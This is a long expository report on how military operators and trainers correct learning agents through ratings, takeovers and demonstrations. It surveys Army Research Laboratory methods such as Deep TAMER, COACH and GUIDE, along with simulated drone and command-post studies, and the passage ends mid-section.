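# How operators and trainers teach, understand and correct military machine learning agents

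## Learning agents, the people who train them, and the problem of partial understanding

Armed forces are developing learning agents, software that learns how to act from data or trial and error instead of following rules written by a programmer. These agents may steer ground robots, fly aircraft, defend computer networks or propose targets. Armed forces want soldiers, pilots and analysts to teach, supervise and correct them. Most people who work with an agent did not build it and know only part of what it has learned.

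Suppose a small scouting robot drives through a doorway ahead of an infantry squad, and the soldier supervising it says "wrong". She may mean that it chose the wrong room, went in too fast, or should have waited for the squad. The robot's software receives only the word and the time at which she said it. To learn from the word, the software must link it to something the robot did. The soldier cannot tell which behavior it was linked to until the robot reaches another doorway similar enough for the change to show.

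### Policies, rewards and missing reasons

*This is my robot* (Yurkovich, McGuire and colleagues, 2020), a study of Marines and a scouting ground robot, uses "robot" for the hardware and "agent" for the software that controls it. In these terms, the soldier at the doorway has to correct the agent, although she is watching the robot.

If a programmer had written the agent's rules, one might be "if the room is dark, stop and switch on the lamp." Anyone with the code could find that line and change it. A learning agent instead has a policy, which *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) defines as a mapping from states to actions. The policy gives an action for every situation the agent's sensors can register. In current agents, it is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose numerical settings, or weights,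 come from training.

One common way to train a policy is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The terms r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the ways events might turn out, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

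A few reward values can produce behaviour that nobody wrote a rule for. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes an agent that moves around a small grid. The agent earns 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Entering one lava tile loses as many points as taking thirty steps, so an agent that maximises its score will cross the tile whenever the safe route is more than thirty steps longer. A real task involves far more situations, and the designers of its reward may not foresee the behaviour it will produce.

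The builders can print every weight in the network, but they won't find a list of reasons there. No single weight stands for "rooms with one exit are dangerous". Anything the network has learned about rooms is spread across many weights, which also affect other decisions. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the US Army Research Laboratory and the Army's Mission Command Battle Lab, says that reinforcement learning policies are often black boxes that people find hard to explain or justify. Watching the agent is of limited help, because a few recorded runs are poor evidence of what a policy will do in other settings.

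Yurkovich and colleagues repeat a generalisation from a research programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that hand-coded rules are the easiest to explain but perform worst, while deep neural networks perform best but are the hardest to explain. There are exceptions, since a very long hand-written program can also be impossible to follow, but the generalisation describes the choice that a buyer of such systems usually faces.

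### Ways of putting a correction in

A correction is any human input meant to change the agent's behaviour. Waytowich and colleagues sort the main kinds by who has control. In a demonstration, the person performs the task and the agent imitates. In an intervention, the two share control, and the person steps in when the agent is about to do something disastrous. In an evaluation, the agent keeps control while the person rates its actions or ranks short clips of its behaviour. Madison and colleagues add constraints that forbid particular actions. In relabelling, a person takes situations the agent reached and supplies the action it should have chosen. *BEE* (2026), a paper on training robots with human help, gives the algorithm DAgger as an example.

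These inputs differ in when they take effect, and a person in a hurry needs to know the difference.

| Input | What the person does | Effect at once | Effect once the policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | None on the policy | Agent imitates the recorded actions |
| Takeover | Seizes the controls mid-task | Person's action replaces the agent's | Agent may copy the person's action or avoid its own earlier one |
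| Rating | Marks behaviour good or bad | None | Agent favours behaviour that scored well |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | None | Agent favours whatever the preferred clips have in common |
| Constraint | Forbids an action | System blocks the action | Agent avoids the action, if the block carries a penalty |
| Relabelling | Supplies the right action for past situations | None | Agent imitates the supplied actions |

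A robot heading for a stairwell will go down it before the soldier has finished pressing "bad". Some algorithms that learn from live ratings adjust the policy within the session, but only after they receive a rating. To stop the robot immediately, the soldier can take over or use a constraint.

Takeovers are the most deceptive of the six because they have both an immediate and a delayed effect. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for teaching industrial robots to assemble parts, the operator's hand controller replaces the policy's action while she holds down a button. The policy resumes when she lets go. *PAKT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a robot that people guide by hand. The system logs everything from the takeover as corrective data and adds it to two stores, one of demonstrations and one of general experience, for later training. The operator has therefore corrected the robot's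 immediate behavior and also supplied training data, whose effect she will not see until the policy has changed.

Constraints can also both protect an agent and teach it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent about to step into lava. The overseer stops the move from reaching the environment, tells the agent that it is still on the same square, and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The block protects the agent immediately but gives it little reason to stop trying. The penalty makes it less likely to try again.

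### Developers, trainers, operators and commanders

Four kinds of people stand around a military learning agent, though one person may fill more than one position.

Developers have the widest powers. According to Abel and colleagues, an engineer designs the reward function, the channels by which information enters and leaves the agent, and the learning algorithm. Developers can also inspect the training data and run the agent through thousands of simulated rooms, but they are seldom present when the agent enters a real room.

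A trainer is a person whose demonstrations, ratings or corrections change what the agent learns. Trainers see the agent's behaviour and whatever the screen shows, and they can change the policy only through the inputs the developer provides. Abel and colleagues treat the agent as a black box to its human teacher so that their method will fit any learning algorithm. They acknowledge that a teacher who does not know what the agent has already learned, how it explores or how it learns cannot give it the most useful advice.

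The operator uses or supervises the agent during the task. She sees a camera feed and some status information, and she can usually take over or switch the agent off. The agent learns from these interventions only if the developer set it up to do so. The commander decides where to use the system, for what purpose and under which rules of engagement. He works largely from reports and can restrict or withdraw the agent, but he does not change its learned policy.

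In conventional machine learning, specialists collect data from users and adjust the model themselves. In interactive machine learning, the user does much of this work, repeatedly inspecting the agent's behaviour and adjusting it in small steps, so a soldier becomes both operator and trainer. If the agent is part of a weapon system, these adjustments are subject to testing rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such systems, requires appropriate tests of any further change after the initial operational tests, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes changes due to machine learning among those that require retesting. An operator's takeover of an armed robot can therefore take effect immediately, while any change the robot learns from it has to wait for testing. The directive does not cover unarmed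 platforms or cyberspace capabilities, so it does not apply to the scouting robot unless the robot is armed.

An operator "in the loop" approves each of the agent's actions before it happens, while an operator "on the loop" watches the agent act by itself and can intervene. In American weapons policy, the approval applies to the target. The Congressional Research Service counts a fire-and-forget missile as "in the loop" if an operator chose its target, even though nobody approves its steering. Machine learning researchers use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely, for almost any training that includes human input. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026 while an update to the Pentagon's directive was pending, says that people routinely conflate the official categories too.

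Neither phrase describes what the person understands. A soldier who approves every doorway the robot proposes is in the loop even if she doesn't know why it proposes some doorways and skips others.

### Two incomplete pictures

The problem of partial understanding is that people must supervise and correct an agent when they only partly understand its learned behaviour and how it uses their feedback. The agent also works from only a partial record of what they want.

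Solomon and colleagues measured how badly people can judge the results of their own corrections. They analysed data from 280 participants, recruited online, who watched the grid agent and marked the actions they would have chosen differently. In each of five rounds, the software searched a small set of ready-made policies for the one that best matched those marks and offered it as an update. The researchers told all participants that an update could make the agent worse.

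Some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had just given their corrections. When the update was harmful across a range of boards, this group chose the better policy only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group saw the two policies on a board chosen to highlight the difference between them, and chose correctly in 72.7% of the harmful cases. Yet the first group rated their display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. They had seen their correction take effect on the familiar board, but not the damage on other boards.

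A correction concerns one situation, but the resulting update can change the agent's actions in many others. People naturally check the situation they corrected, which is where the update is most likely to look good. This mechanism does not depend on who the participants were, although collecting balls on a grid is very different from reconnaissance, and trained soldiers might do better.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes what has to happen before an agent can learn from a person's remark. The system records a measurement m, such as a button press or a spoken word. A translation step φ then turns it into a pair, φ: m → (T, r), where T is the target, the behaviour the remark is about, and r is a number rating that behaviour. If the soldier says "wrong", a simple program that sorts words into positive and negative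 could supply r = −1. The target is harder to identify, because it could be the last movement of the wheels, the decision to enter, the whole approach to the building, or a feature of all of these, such as speed. If the system picks the wheel movement when the soldier meant the decision to enter, the robot may learn to hesitate at doorways but still choose the same rooms.

Timing makes this worse. Waytowich and colleagues note that when an agent acts faster than a person can react, it is hard to tell which action the feedback refers to. Finding the earlier action responsible for a later result is called credit assignment, and it is a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning even when no human is involved. People also change their standards as the agent changes. A trainer may praise a robot's clumsy entry in the first week because it got through the door at all, then mark down the same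 entry in the third, leaving the algorithm with opposite scores for the same behaviour.

Even a takeover can be interpreted in more than one way. According to *BEE*, some methods treat the person's actions as something to imitate, and others treat the intervention itself as information about reward. *UniIntervene++* (2026), another paper on robot training, cites a system called Sirius that uses takeovers both as corrective labels and as evidence of how much the person trusts the robot. If a soldier grabs the controls because an officer has called the squad back, any of these methods could wrongly record the takeover as a judgement of the robot's driving. Metz and colleagues point out that a system may also interpret the absence of feedback as agreement, when the person may have been looking the other way.

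Sometimes the agent receives no sign that a person intervened. In the lava example, it observes a large penalty and stays on the same square, but its data do not distinguish a human veto from an effect of the terrain.

### What a workable picture would contain

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer three terms for what people and robots need from each other when they work on a task together. They developed the terms for robots in general, not only those that learn, and Yurkovich and colleagues later applied them to Marines.

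- Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, available to the other. The robot shows that it has lost its map; the soldier's position reaches the robot.
- Predictability means that each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does, by an order or by something as light as a warning.

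With a learning agent, these properties interfere with one another. A soldier directs a robot based on her mental model, which is her working picture of what it will do and why. Her directions don't change an ordinary robot's rules, but if they also train the robot, they can make that model outdated. She therefore has to check the model more often when an agent learns from her more readily.

Johnson and colleagues ask designers to supply enough of each property for the work the partners do together, and warn that too much information can do as much harm as too little. That leaves open how much is enough for a person who must supervise and correct a learning agent. Minimal workable insight is the least an operator must know about an agent's behaviour to do both effectively. It can be provisionally defined as three abilities.

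1. The operator can predict what the agent will do in ordinary conditions. The soldier knows how the robot normally enters a room, even if she could not say why it enters that way.
2. She can notice when the agent has left those conditions, for instance because smoke has filled the corridor and its camera is returning images unlike any in its training.
3. She knows what a correction will change. Before she says "wrong", she knows whether the word will stop the robot now or only alter a later version of its policy, and whether it will affect this doorway or every doorway.

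## Teaching an agent by live feedback: the US Army Research Laboratory's methods

When a trainer tells a robot it is "wrong", the effect depends on the robot's learning algorithm. Since at least 2017, the US Army Research Laboratory has worked on algorithms that learn from such feedback while the agent is performing its task, so that people who cannot program can retrain it. University researchers have meanwhile developed a rival family of methods. The two families differ mainly in what feedback means, and a trainer who does not know which meaning applies can make an agent perform worse by praising it.

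### Predicting the trainer's rating

The laboratory started from TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in the late 2000s. A TAMER agent learns from a trainer's live ratings. The method assumes that the trainer follows an unspoken rule, H(s,a), which gives a rating to every action a in every situation s. The agent cannot see this rule, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ, from the ratings it has received and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not calculate what the action will lead to later, because the trainer is supposed to consider the consequences when rating.

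The original version used a simple linear formula for Ĥ, which could not handle raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a deep neural network.

1. Before any trainer arrives, a network learns to compress images. For a video game, it reduced two consecutive screens (51,200 numbers) to 100 numbers, using screens recorded during random play.
2. As the agent acts, a second, much smaller network predicts the trainer's rating of each available action, and the agent takes the best one.
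3. When the trainer gives a rating h, the software pairs it with every recent action it might refer to and adjusts the small network so that its predictions move towards h.
4. The software stores these pairs and keeps retraining on random samples of them, once every ten time steps. Trainers gave a rating only about once every 25 steps.

The stored pairs let the agent learn a lot from a few ratings. But the software keeps every rating for the whole session and has no way to withdraw one, so a trainer who presses the wrong button can only outweigh the mistake with later ratings.

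To decide which actions a rating refers to, Deep TAMER uses a weighted squared loss, a number that training tries to make small:

ℓ = w · [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

The bracket is the gap between the predicted and the actual rating. The weight w is the probability that the trainer meant this particular action. If the action began at time tˢ and ended at tᵉ, and the rating arrived at tᶠ, then

w = ∫ f(t) dt, taken from tᶠ − tᵉ to tᶠ − tˢ,

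where f describes how long people take to respond. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely, so f equals 1/3.8 inside that window and zero outside it.

Suppose the scouting robot spends two seconds turning towards a doorway, two seconds driving through it and one second switching on its lamp. At the end of the fifth second the soldier says "wrong", meaning the driving, and the software records this as h = −1. Suppose also that the software can adjust each prediction Ĥ separately, by the rule new Ĥ = old Ĥ − 0.1 × 2w(old Ĥ − h), where 0.1 is the step size.

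| Action | Time before the word | Weight w | Prediction before | Weighted loss | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 3 to 5 s | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Driving through | 1 to 3 s | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.34 |
| Lamp on | 0 to 1 s | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The prediction for driving through falls most, as she wanted. The prediction for the lamp also falls a little, although she had no complaint about it. This error will tend to average out if she rates the robot many more times and the lamp sometimes comes on before praise, but a single remark isn't enough to correct it.

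Warnell and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game Bowling, in which the maximum score is 270. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly a thousand ratings. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes. By the end, all nine had at least matched their trainers, and six played better. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and published systems of the time scored only 35 to 70 after days of training. People could therefore train an agent to play better than they did, as long as they could tell a good throw from a bad one. However, the test covered only one simple game, and experimenters were on hand to answer questions during practice.

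The result also depended on the assumed delay between an agent's decision and the trainer's feedback. The agents learned less well when Warnell and colleagues tried a delay distribution that favoured quick reactions. Trainers had been waiting to see how many pins fell, so they rated a throw two to four seconds after the decisions that shaped it. A developer who sets this delay is guessing whether trainers will judge the action or its outcome, and trainers would do better if they knew which one the developer had assumed.

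### Praise that fades

TAMER and Deep TAMER assume that the trainer's unspoken rule for giving feedback does not depend on how well the agent currently performs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group, and in the final round every group saw the same passable route. People rated the first step of that route differently depending on what the dog had done before. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating was 9.8 from people who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had watched a passable one and −10.8 from those who had watched a good one.

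A standard quantity in reinforcement learning behaves in much the same way. Let Q(s,a) be the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. Let V(s) be the total it can expect if it follows its current policy from the start, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The advantage of an action is the difference:

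A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose that rushing in at the doorway is worth 2, entering slowly 6 and waiting for the squad 10, and that these values stay the same even when the robot's habits there change.

| What the robot now does | V | Advantage of rushing | Advantage of entering slowly | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rushes | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Rushes half the time, waits half the time | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
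| Always waits | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

Waiting is the best action throughout, but its advantage shrinks from 8 to 0 as the robot masters it. People similarly stop praising a behavior once it becomes routine. The advantage of entering slowly falls from +4 to −4, as with the passable dog.

Giving less praise as an agent learns is sensible teaching, but it can undo what the agent has learned if the agent treats each rating as the true value of an action. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately caused this failure with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They used a burst of rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one ordinary reward for staying, it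 drove forward.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the burst of rewards added up to 8, so the predicted rating for staying is 8, and the prediction for driving forward is 5. With both objects in view, the robot stays because 8 is more than 5. The trainer, satisfied, gives a single +1. The software treats this 1 as the latest evidence of what staying is worth and moves its prediction halfway there, to (8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5. Driving forward now has the higher prediction, so the trainer sees the robot drive forward after being praised for staying.

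If the trainer stops praising the agent altogether, the effect depends on the interface. TAMER makes no change when it receives no rating, so the prediction stays at 8. A system that records a rating at every step may log her silence as a zero. The same halfway rule then cuts the prediction to 4, and the agent abandons an action it had mastered because she stopped praising it.

### Ratings as a comparison with recent behaviour

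MacGlashan and colleagues designed an alternative called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It treats the trainer's feedback f as an estimate of advantage and uses it to change the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the policy's adjustable settings, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, and α is the step size. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move the settings to make that action more likely. Any positive f makes the action more likely, a negative f makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. In the ball example, a +1 for staying makes staying more likely, whatever rewards came before.

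COACH also keeps a fading record of recent decisions, called an eligibility trace, so that one rating can affect several of them. On the TurtleBot, the trainer could press +1, −1 or +4. The first two used a record that faded by 5% at each decision. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a decision lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. The +4 button used a record that faded by 0.01% per decision, so a decision took nearly four minutes to lose half its weight. Pressing +4 therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session, though a newcomer would probably take it to mean "four times as good".

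With these controls, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them and failed on the two that had to be built from simpler parts. The researcher knew exactly what each button did, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a soldier could teach the robot.

The same caution applies to the neural network version. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained agents in the video game Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room's perimeter. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred ratings to teach, but both trainers had co-written the paper. On the same tasks, Deep TAMER sometimes forgot what it had learned and never recovered. The researchers' own agent also had lapses but usually recovered.

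The researchers found that trainers grow frustrated when feedback has no visible effect, so they kept the probabilities of the available actions close together, which lets a few ratings change the agent's preferred action. The agent always took the most probable action, because switching at random would have made its behavior hard to follow. Such an agent can turn left every time and appear certain when left is only slightly more probable than right and one careless rating could reverse the habit.

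Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a flaw in COACH. It leaves the discount factor γ out of its updates, so later rewards count in full. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. If the task sets γ at 0.5, left is worth only 9, but COACH behaves as though γ were 1, values left at 14 and chooses it. In a military task, an agent trained this way could wait for a later gain when its commander needs a result now.

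Their variant, episodic COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges under three kinds of feedback, which a soldier might easily confuse with one another.

- Reward feedback rates the immediate result of the step. The robot got through the door undamaged, so she marks it up.
- Policy feedback is 1 if the robot did what she would have done and 0 if it did not.
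- Advantage feedback says how much better or worse the action was than the robot's current habit.

In Shah and colleagues' tests on a ten-by-ten grid, TAMER did badly with reward feedback because it chose actions for the best immediate rating and ignored what came next. The original COACH goes wrong under reward and policy feedback, though they accept the earlier argument that it should converge when the trainer gives true advantages. The convergence proofs for the episodic version require a consistent trainer. Even then, the policy can settle at a local optimum, where no small change improves it but a very different policy would be better, or at a saddle point, where it stalls although some small changes would help.

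Advantage feedback is the most demanding kind for a trainer to give. V(s) depends on the agent's current policy, so she would have to see inside the agent to give an exact advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people estimate the policy by watching. Her feedback therefore depends on her mental model of the agent. If she believes the robot still rushes through doors when it has already learned to wait, she will give a slow entry +4 where the correct figure is −4, and teach it to abandon the better habit of waiting.

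### From demonstration to practice alone

Teaching an untrained agent through ratings is slow, and flying an untrained drone just so that someone can rate it poorly is expensive. Waytowich and colleagues proposed the Cycle-of-Learning, which uses the different kinds of human input in a fixed order modelled on how people teach each other.

The trainer first demonstrates the task, then takes over only when she must, and later only rates what the agent does. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function that would explain her choices. Each takeover adds more demonstrations and a reward signal based on how much she had to intervene. Finally, the agent practises without her by ordinary reinforcement learning, scoring itself with the inferred reward function.

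The agent could move from one stage to the next when it reaches a set level of performance, when the person has no more time to give, or when its actions show a higher advantage than the person's. Waytowich and colleagues left the choice open, and their 2018 paper reported no experiments. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020), a dissertation sponsored by the Army laboratory, tested the approach on simulated drones that had to avoid collisions and land. Combining demonstrations with interventions taught the agent faster and from less data than conventional supervised learning. The full cycle also needed fewer interactions with the simulator than the leading algorithms of the time.

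This order protects the equipment early in training and reduces the person's workload later. Its weak point is the inferred reward because, as Waytowich and colleagues note, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a soldier who demonstrates waiting at three dark doorways may want the robot to wait for the squad or to wait whenever it is dark, and her demonstrations fit both. If she meant the squad but the software infers darkness, the robot will practise the wrong behaviour after she has gone, when nobody is there to correct it.

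### Fifty trainers and a learned stand-in

Most experiments with live feedback had used fewer than ten trainers, often the designers themselves. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, a study from Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory with Army funding, recruited 50 adults who knew nothing of the algorithm or the tasks. Each moved a mouse over a scale to show how well the agent was doing, which produced a continuous rating at every step instead of an occasional button press. The software shifted the ratings back by a fixed delay, two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze tasks, and added them to the task's own reward:

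r = r(human) + r(environment)

In one maze the agent searched for treasure, and in the other it chased a hiding opponent. The environment gave 10 points for success and subtracted 1 for every step, so an agent that had never succeeded had little to learn from. The trainer's ratings gave it more feedback. While she rated the agent, a second network learned to predict her ratings. After ten minutes she stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for ten more.

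In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without human help, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the time. The gain in bowling was slight because the agent made one choice per roll and received points after each, which already gave plain reinforcement learning enough feedback to learn from. Live feedback seems to help most in tasks where success is rare and a person can recognise progress towards it, as in much reconnaissance.

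Trainers differed widely. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone six short tests, such as mentally rotating shapes and reacting to a colour change. The 15 people with the best scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. During the second ten minutes, the agent learned from a stand-in network that imitated the trainer. Zhang and colleagues don't know how this network interprets the agent's behaviour, and they list this as an open question.

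GUIDE adds ratings to reward, so it is vulnerable to the fading praise that COACH was built to handle. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of the same 50 people and found the expected drift. Many trainers rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times.

Their remedy is to trust comparisons over a few seconds and ignore the absolute numbers. Suppose a trainer rates exploring at 0.6 and standing still at 0.1 in the first minute, then −0.2 and −0.7 in the eighth. By the raw numbers, exploring in the eighth minute is worse than standing still in the first. Within each minute, though, she preferred exploring. Pref-GUIDE takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. It counts a pair as a tie if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then trains a reward model r so that the probability of preferring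 behaviour A to behaviour B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

With the 15 best-scoring trainers, this method beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze because some people's ratings were too noisy even over five seconds. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on every pair and trained on the share of votes each behaviour received. The voting version did best overall, and in both mazes it beat rewards experts had designed by hand.

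Pooling feedback makes the agent less sensitive to poor feedback from any one trainer. But each trainer's feedback counts for only one-fiftieth of the total, so a soldier who corrects a pooled agent may see no change even when her correction is right. Some more recent work on robots, including the PAKT and UniIntervene++ papers of 2026, relies instead on people taking control of the robot.

### What a command post would need

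In the longer term, the laboratory plans for staff officers in command posts to correct software that drafts courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Madison and colleagues call this scalable interactive machine learning, and their 2024 paper mostly lists what the approach still lacks.

Disagreement among trainers is an important unsolved problem. Most existing methods learn from one person or merge everyone's feedback as though it came from one. In a headquarters, an intelligence officer may mark a plan down for using an exposed road, while a logistics officer marks it up because only that road can carry fuel. If the two ratings are averaged, the software learns that the road does not matter. Madison and colleagues suggest weighting people by expertise or by the quality of their input, and they want the software to pass on critical information that only a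 minority holds. A vote of the kind Ji and Chen used would tend to discard that information, since the one officer who knows that a bridge is down would be outvoted by everyone who does not. Few methods for training multiple agents let people give feedback throughout training, and people watching several agents on a screen may also blame the wrong one.

Staff also rotate, and Madison and colleagues want the software to keep what it has learned when an officer moves on, so that her successor does not have to start again. That would preserve expertise as well as the departed officer's preferences. The successor would supervise an agent shaped by corrections she never saw, and it might be months before she encountered a situation in which they affected its behavior.

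Broken communications make all this harder. Enemy jamming may isolate a command post for hours, or reduce the number of available officers from twenty to two. Agents at separate posts would then see different information and, if they kept learning, receive different corrections, so copies of the same agent could diverge. Existing methods for agents with limited contact assume simple constraints, such as a fixed delay or a maximum range. Madison and colleagues also want agents to take feedback from several levels of command at once, whereas current methods accept it from only one. In 2024 they expected small applications within five years and more advanced systems by 2040.

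The laboratory's algorithms treat the person as a source of ratings and leave out her workload and her trust in the agent. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, put both into a simulation of a human and an AI agent that learn from each other. Six quantities change over time: the human's expertise, the agent's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust, the agent's authority to act and the human's mental workload. The equation for authority, U, is

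rate of change of U = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where T is trust, S is shared awareness and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. Trust and shared awareness raise the agent's authority, and uncertainty lowers it.

The test case is a planned cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour and might also cut hospital data links. The human and the agent must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military gain. With the starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose, authority initially rises at a rate of 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18. For the first half hour, both partners learn and the plan remains narrowly lawful. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight mechanism can reduce the agent's autonomy, and the agent abruptly loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the planning window, which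 would force the team to delay, abandon or redraw the strike. Maathuis and Cools call the balance "fragile" when uncertainty is high.

The simulation involved no people and no working AI agent, so the 44% follows from its equations and coefficients. The equation above already makes autonomy shrink under uncertainty, which is one of the results expected from doctrine that Maathuis and Cools cite as showing the model to be effective. Testing whether trust really grows as people train an agent takes experiments, such as the one with Marines and their scouting robot. The simulation does identify a quantity that the feedback studies did not measure, which is how fast a person's trust falls compared with how fast the system can hand control back to her.

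## Corrections in two simulated battles: an airport and a carrier group

Most experiments with live feedback pair one trainer with one agent. An operator in a battle may supervise several agents, and when something goes wrong she has to work out which one caused it and when. Synced's *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (2025) describes researchers who try to identify which agent in a team of language-model agents caused a failure, and at which step it made the decisive error. People faced similar questions in two studies of simulated battles. In the first, they could see a drone going the wrong way and take over. In the second, they had to judge advice from two advisers by a score at the end of the game.

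### Five drones and one intruder

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which five friendly drones protect an airport's restricted zone from one hostile drone. The team that built it included researchers from the University of Alberta and the defence company Thales, and air defence experts advised on the design. The simulated airspace is flat. Drones fly at up to 10 metres per second, and a defender must come within 10 metres of the intruder to disable it. A ground radar scans for the intruder once a second and misses it 5% of the time. The intruder starts about a kilometre away, so the defenders have to anticipate its path. In the easier version, the intruder flies through three fixed points, and in the harder one it flies through a single point that changes at random.

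Each defending drone receives only 12 numbers: its horizontal and vertical distances from the intruder and from the centre of the zone, at three successive moments. At each step it turns one way or the other. The team earns 1 point if any drone disables the intruder and loses 1 if the intruder enters the zone. Each drone also earns a small reward for moving closer to the intruder, because otherwise it would learn nothing until one side won.

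The operator sees much more on her screen, which shows a map with all five drones, their detection ranges and the intruder, if the sensors have found it. She selects a drone with one mouse click and sends it to a point on the map with another. The drone flies there by the shortest path, and when it has no more points to visit, the learned policy takes over again. She can delete a point if she guessed wrong, pause the simulation or run it at up to five times normal speed.

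This difference limits what a drone can learn from her. Suppose she sends the third drone north because the second has left a gap there. The third drone's 12 numbers contain nothing about the second, so its policy cannot learn "cover the gap". At best it learns to turn north when the intruder and the zone are at roughly the same distances as when she gave the order, whether or not there is a gap.

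### How the corrections entered training

Thirty people agreed to take part, and 11 both supplied demonstrations and completed the questionnaires. They came from mailing lists of computing students and partner organisations, and their average age was 26. About 90% were familiar with AI and games, but 80% had no experience of drone control or defence.

In the first round, each person directed all five drones. In the second, they supervised drones that had already learned the task and stepped in when they thought it necessary. Each round had 30 to 40 episodes per person and took 30 to 40 minutes. Islam and colleagues kept 500 winning episodes from each round. They call the first set "human demonstrations" and the second "policy corrections".

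The researchers then trained new agents from scratch. Each batch of training data was 30% stored episodes and 70% the new agent's own practice. The people in the second round therefore took immediate control of the drones in front of them but taught a different agent, which they never supervised.

The training method came from earlier work on learning from demonstrations. It uses the rewards over several steps to update the value of an earlier turn, so credit for a successful interception can reach the turns that led to it. It can also include a term that makes the agent prefer the demonstrator's action:

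J = max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a)] − Q(s,a*)

Q again stands for expected future reward, and a* is the action the person took in situation s. The margin l is zero for the person's action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the person turned left, and the agent's Q is 0.5 for left and 0.9 for right. The term is then (0.9 + 0.8) − 0.5 = 1.2, and training is meant to reduce it. It reaches zero only when Q for left is at least 0.8 higher than Q for right.

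This term trains the agent to copy the operator's correction. Without it, the agent treats the correction as more experience and learns from what happened after the turn. *Human-AI interactions in real-world complex environments using a comprehensive reinforcement learning framework* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023), an earlier pilot, left the term out because it had not improved learning. The later paper includes the term in its formula but mentions only the reward-based terms when it describes the updates. An operator would want to know whether her system uses the term, because only the term would push the agent to copy a turn she made for a bad reason.

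### Faster learning and lighter work

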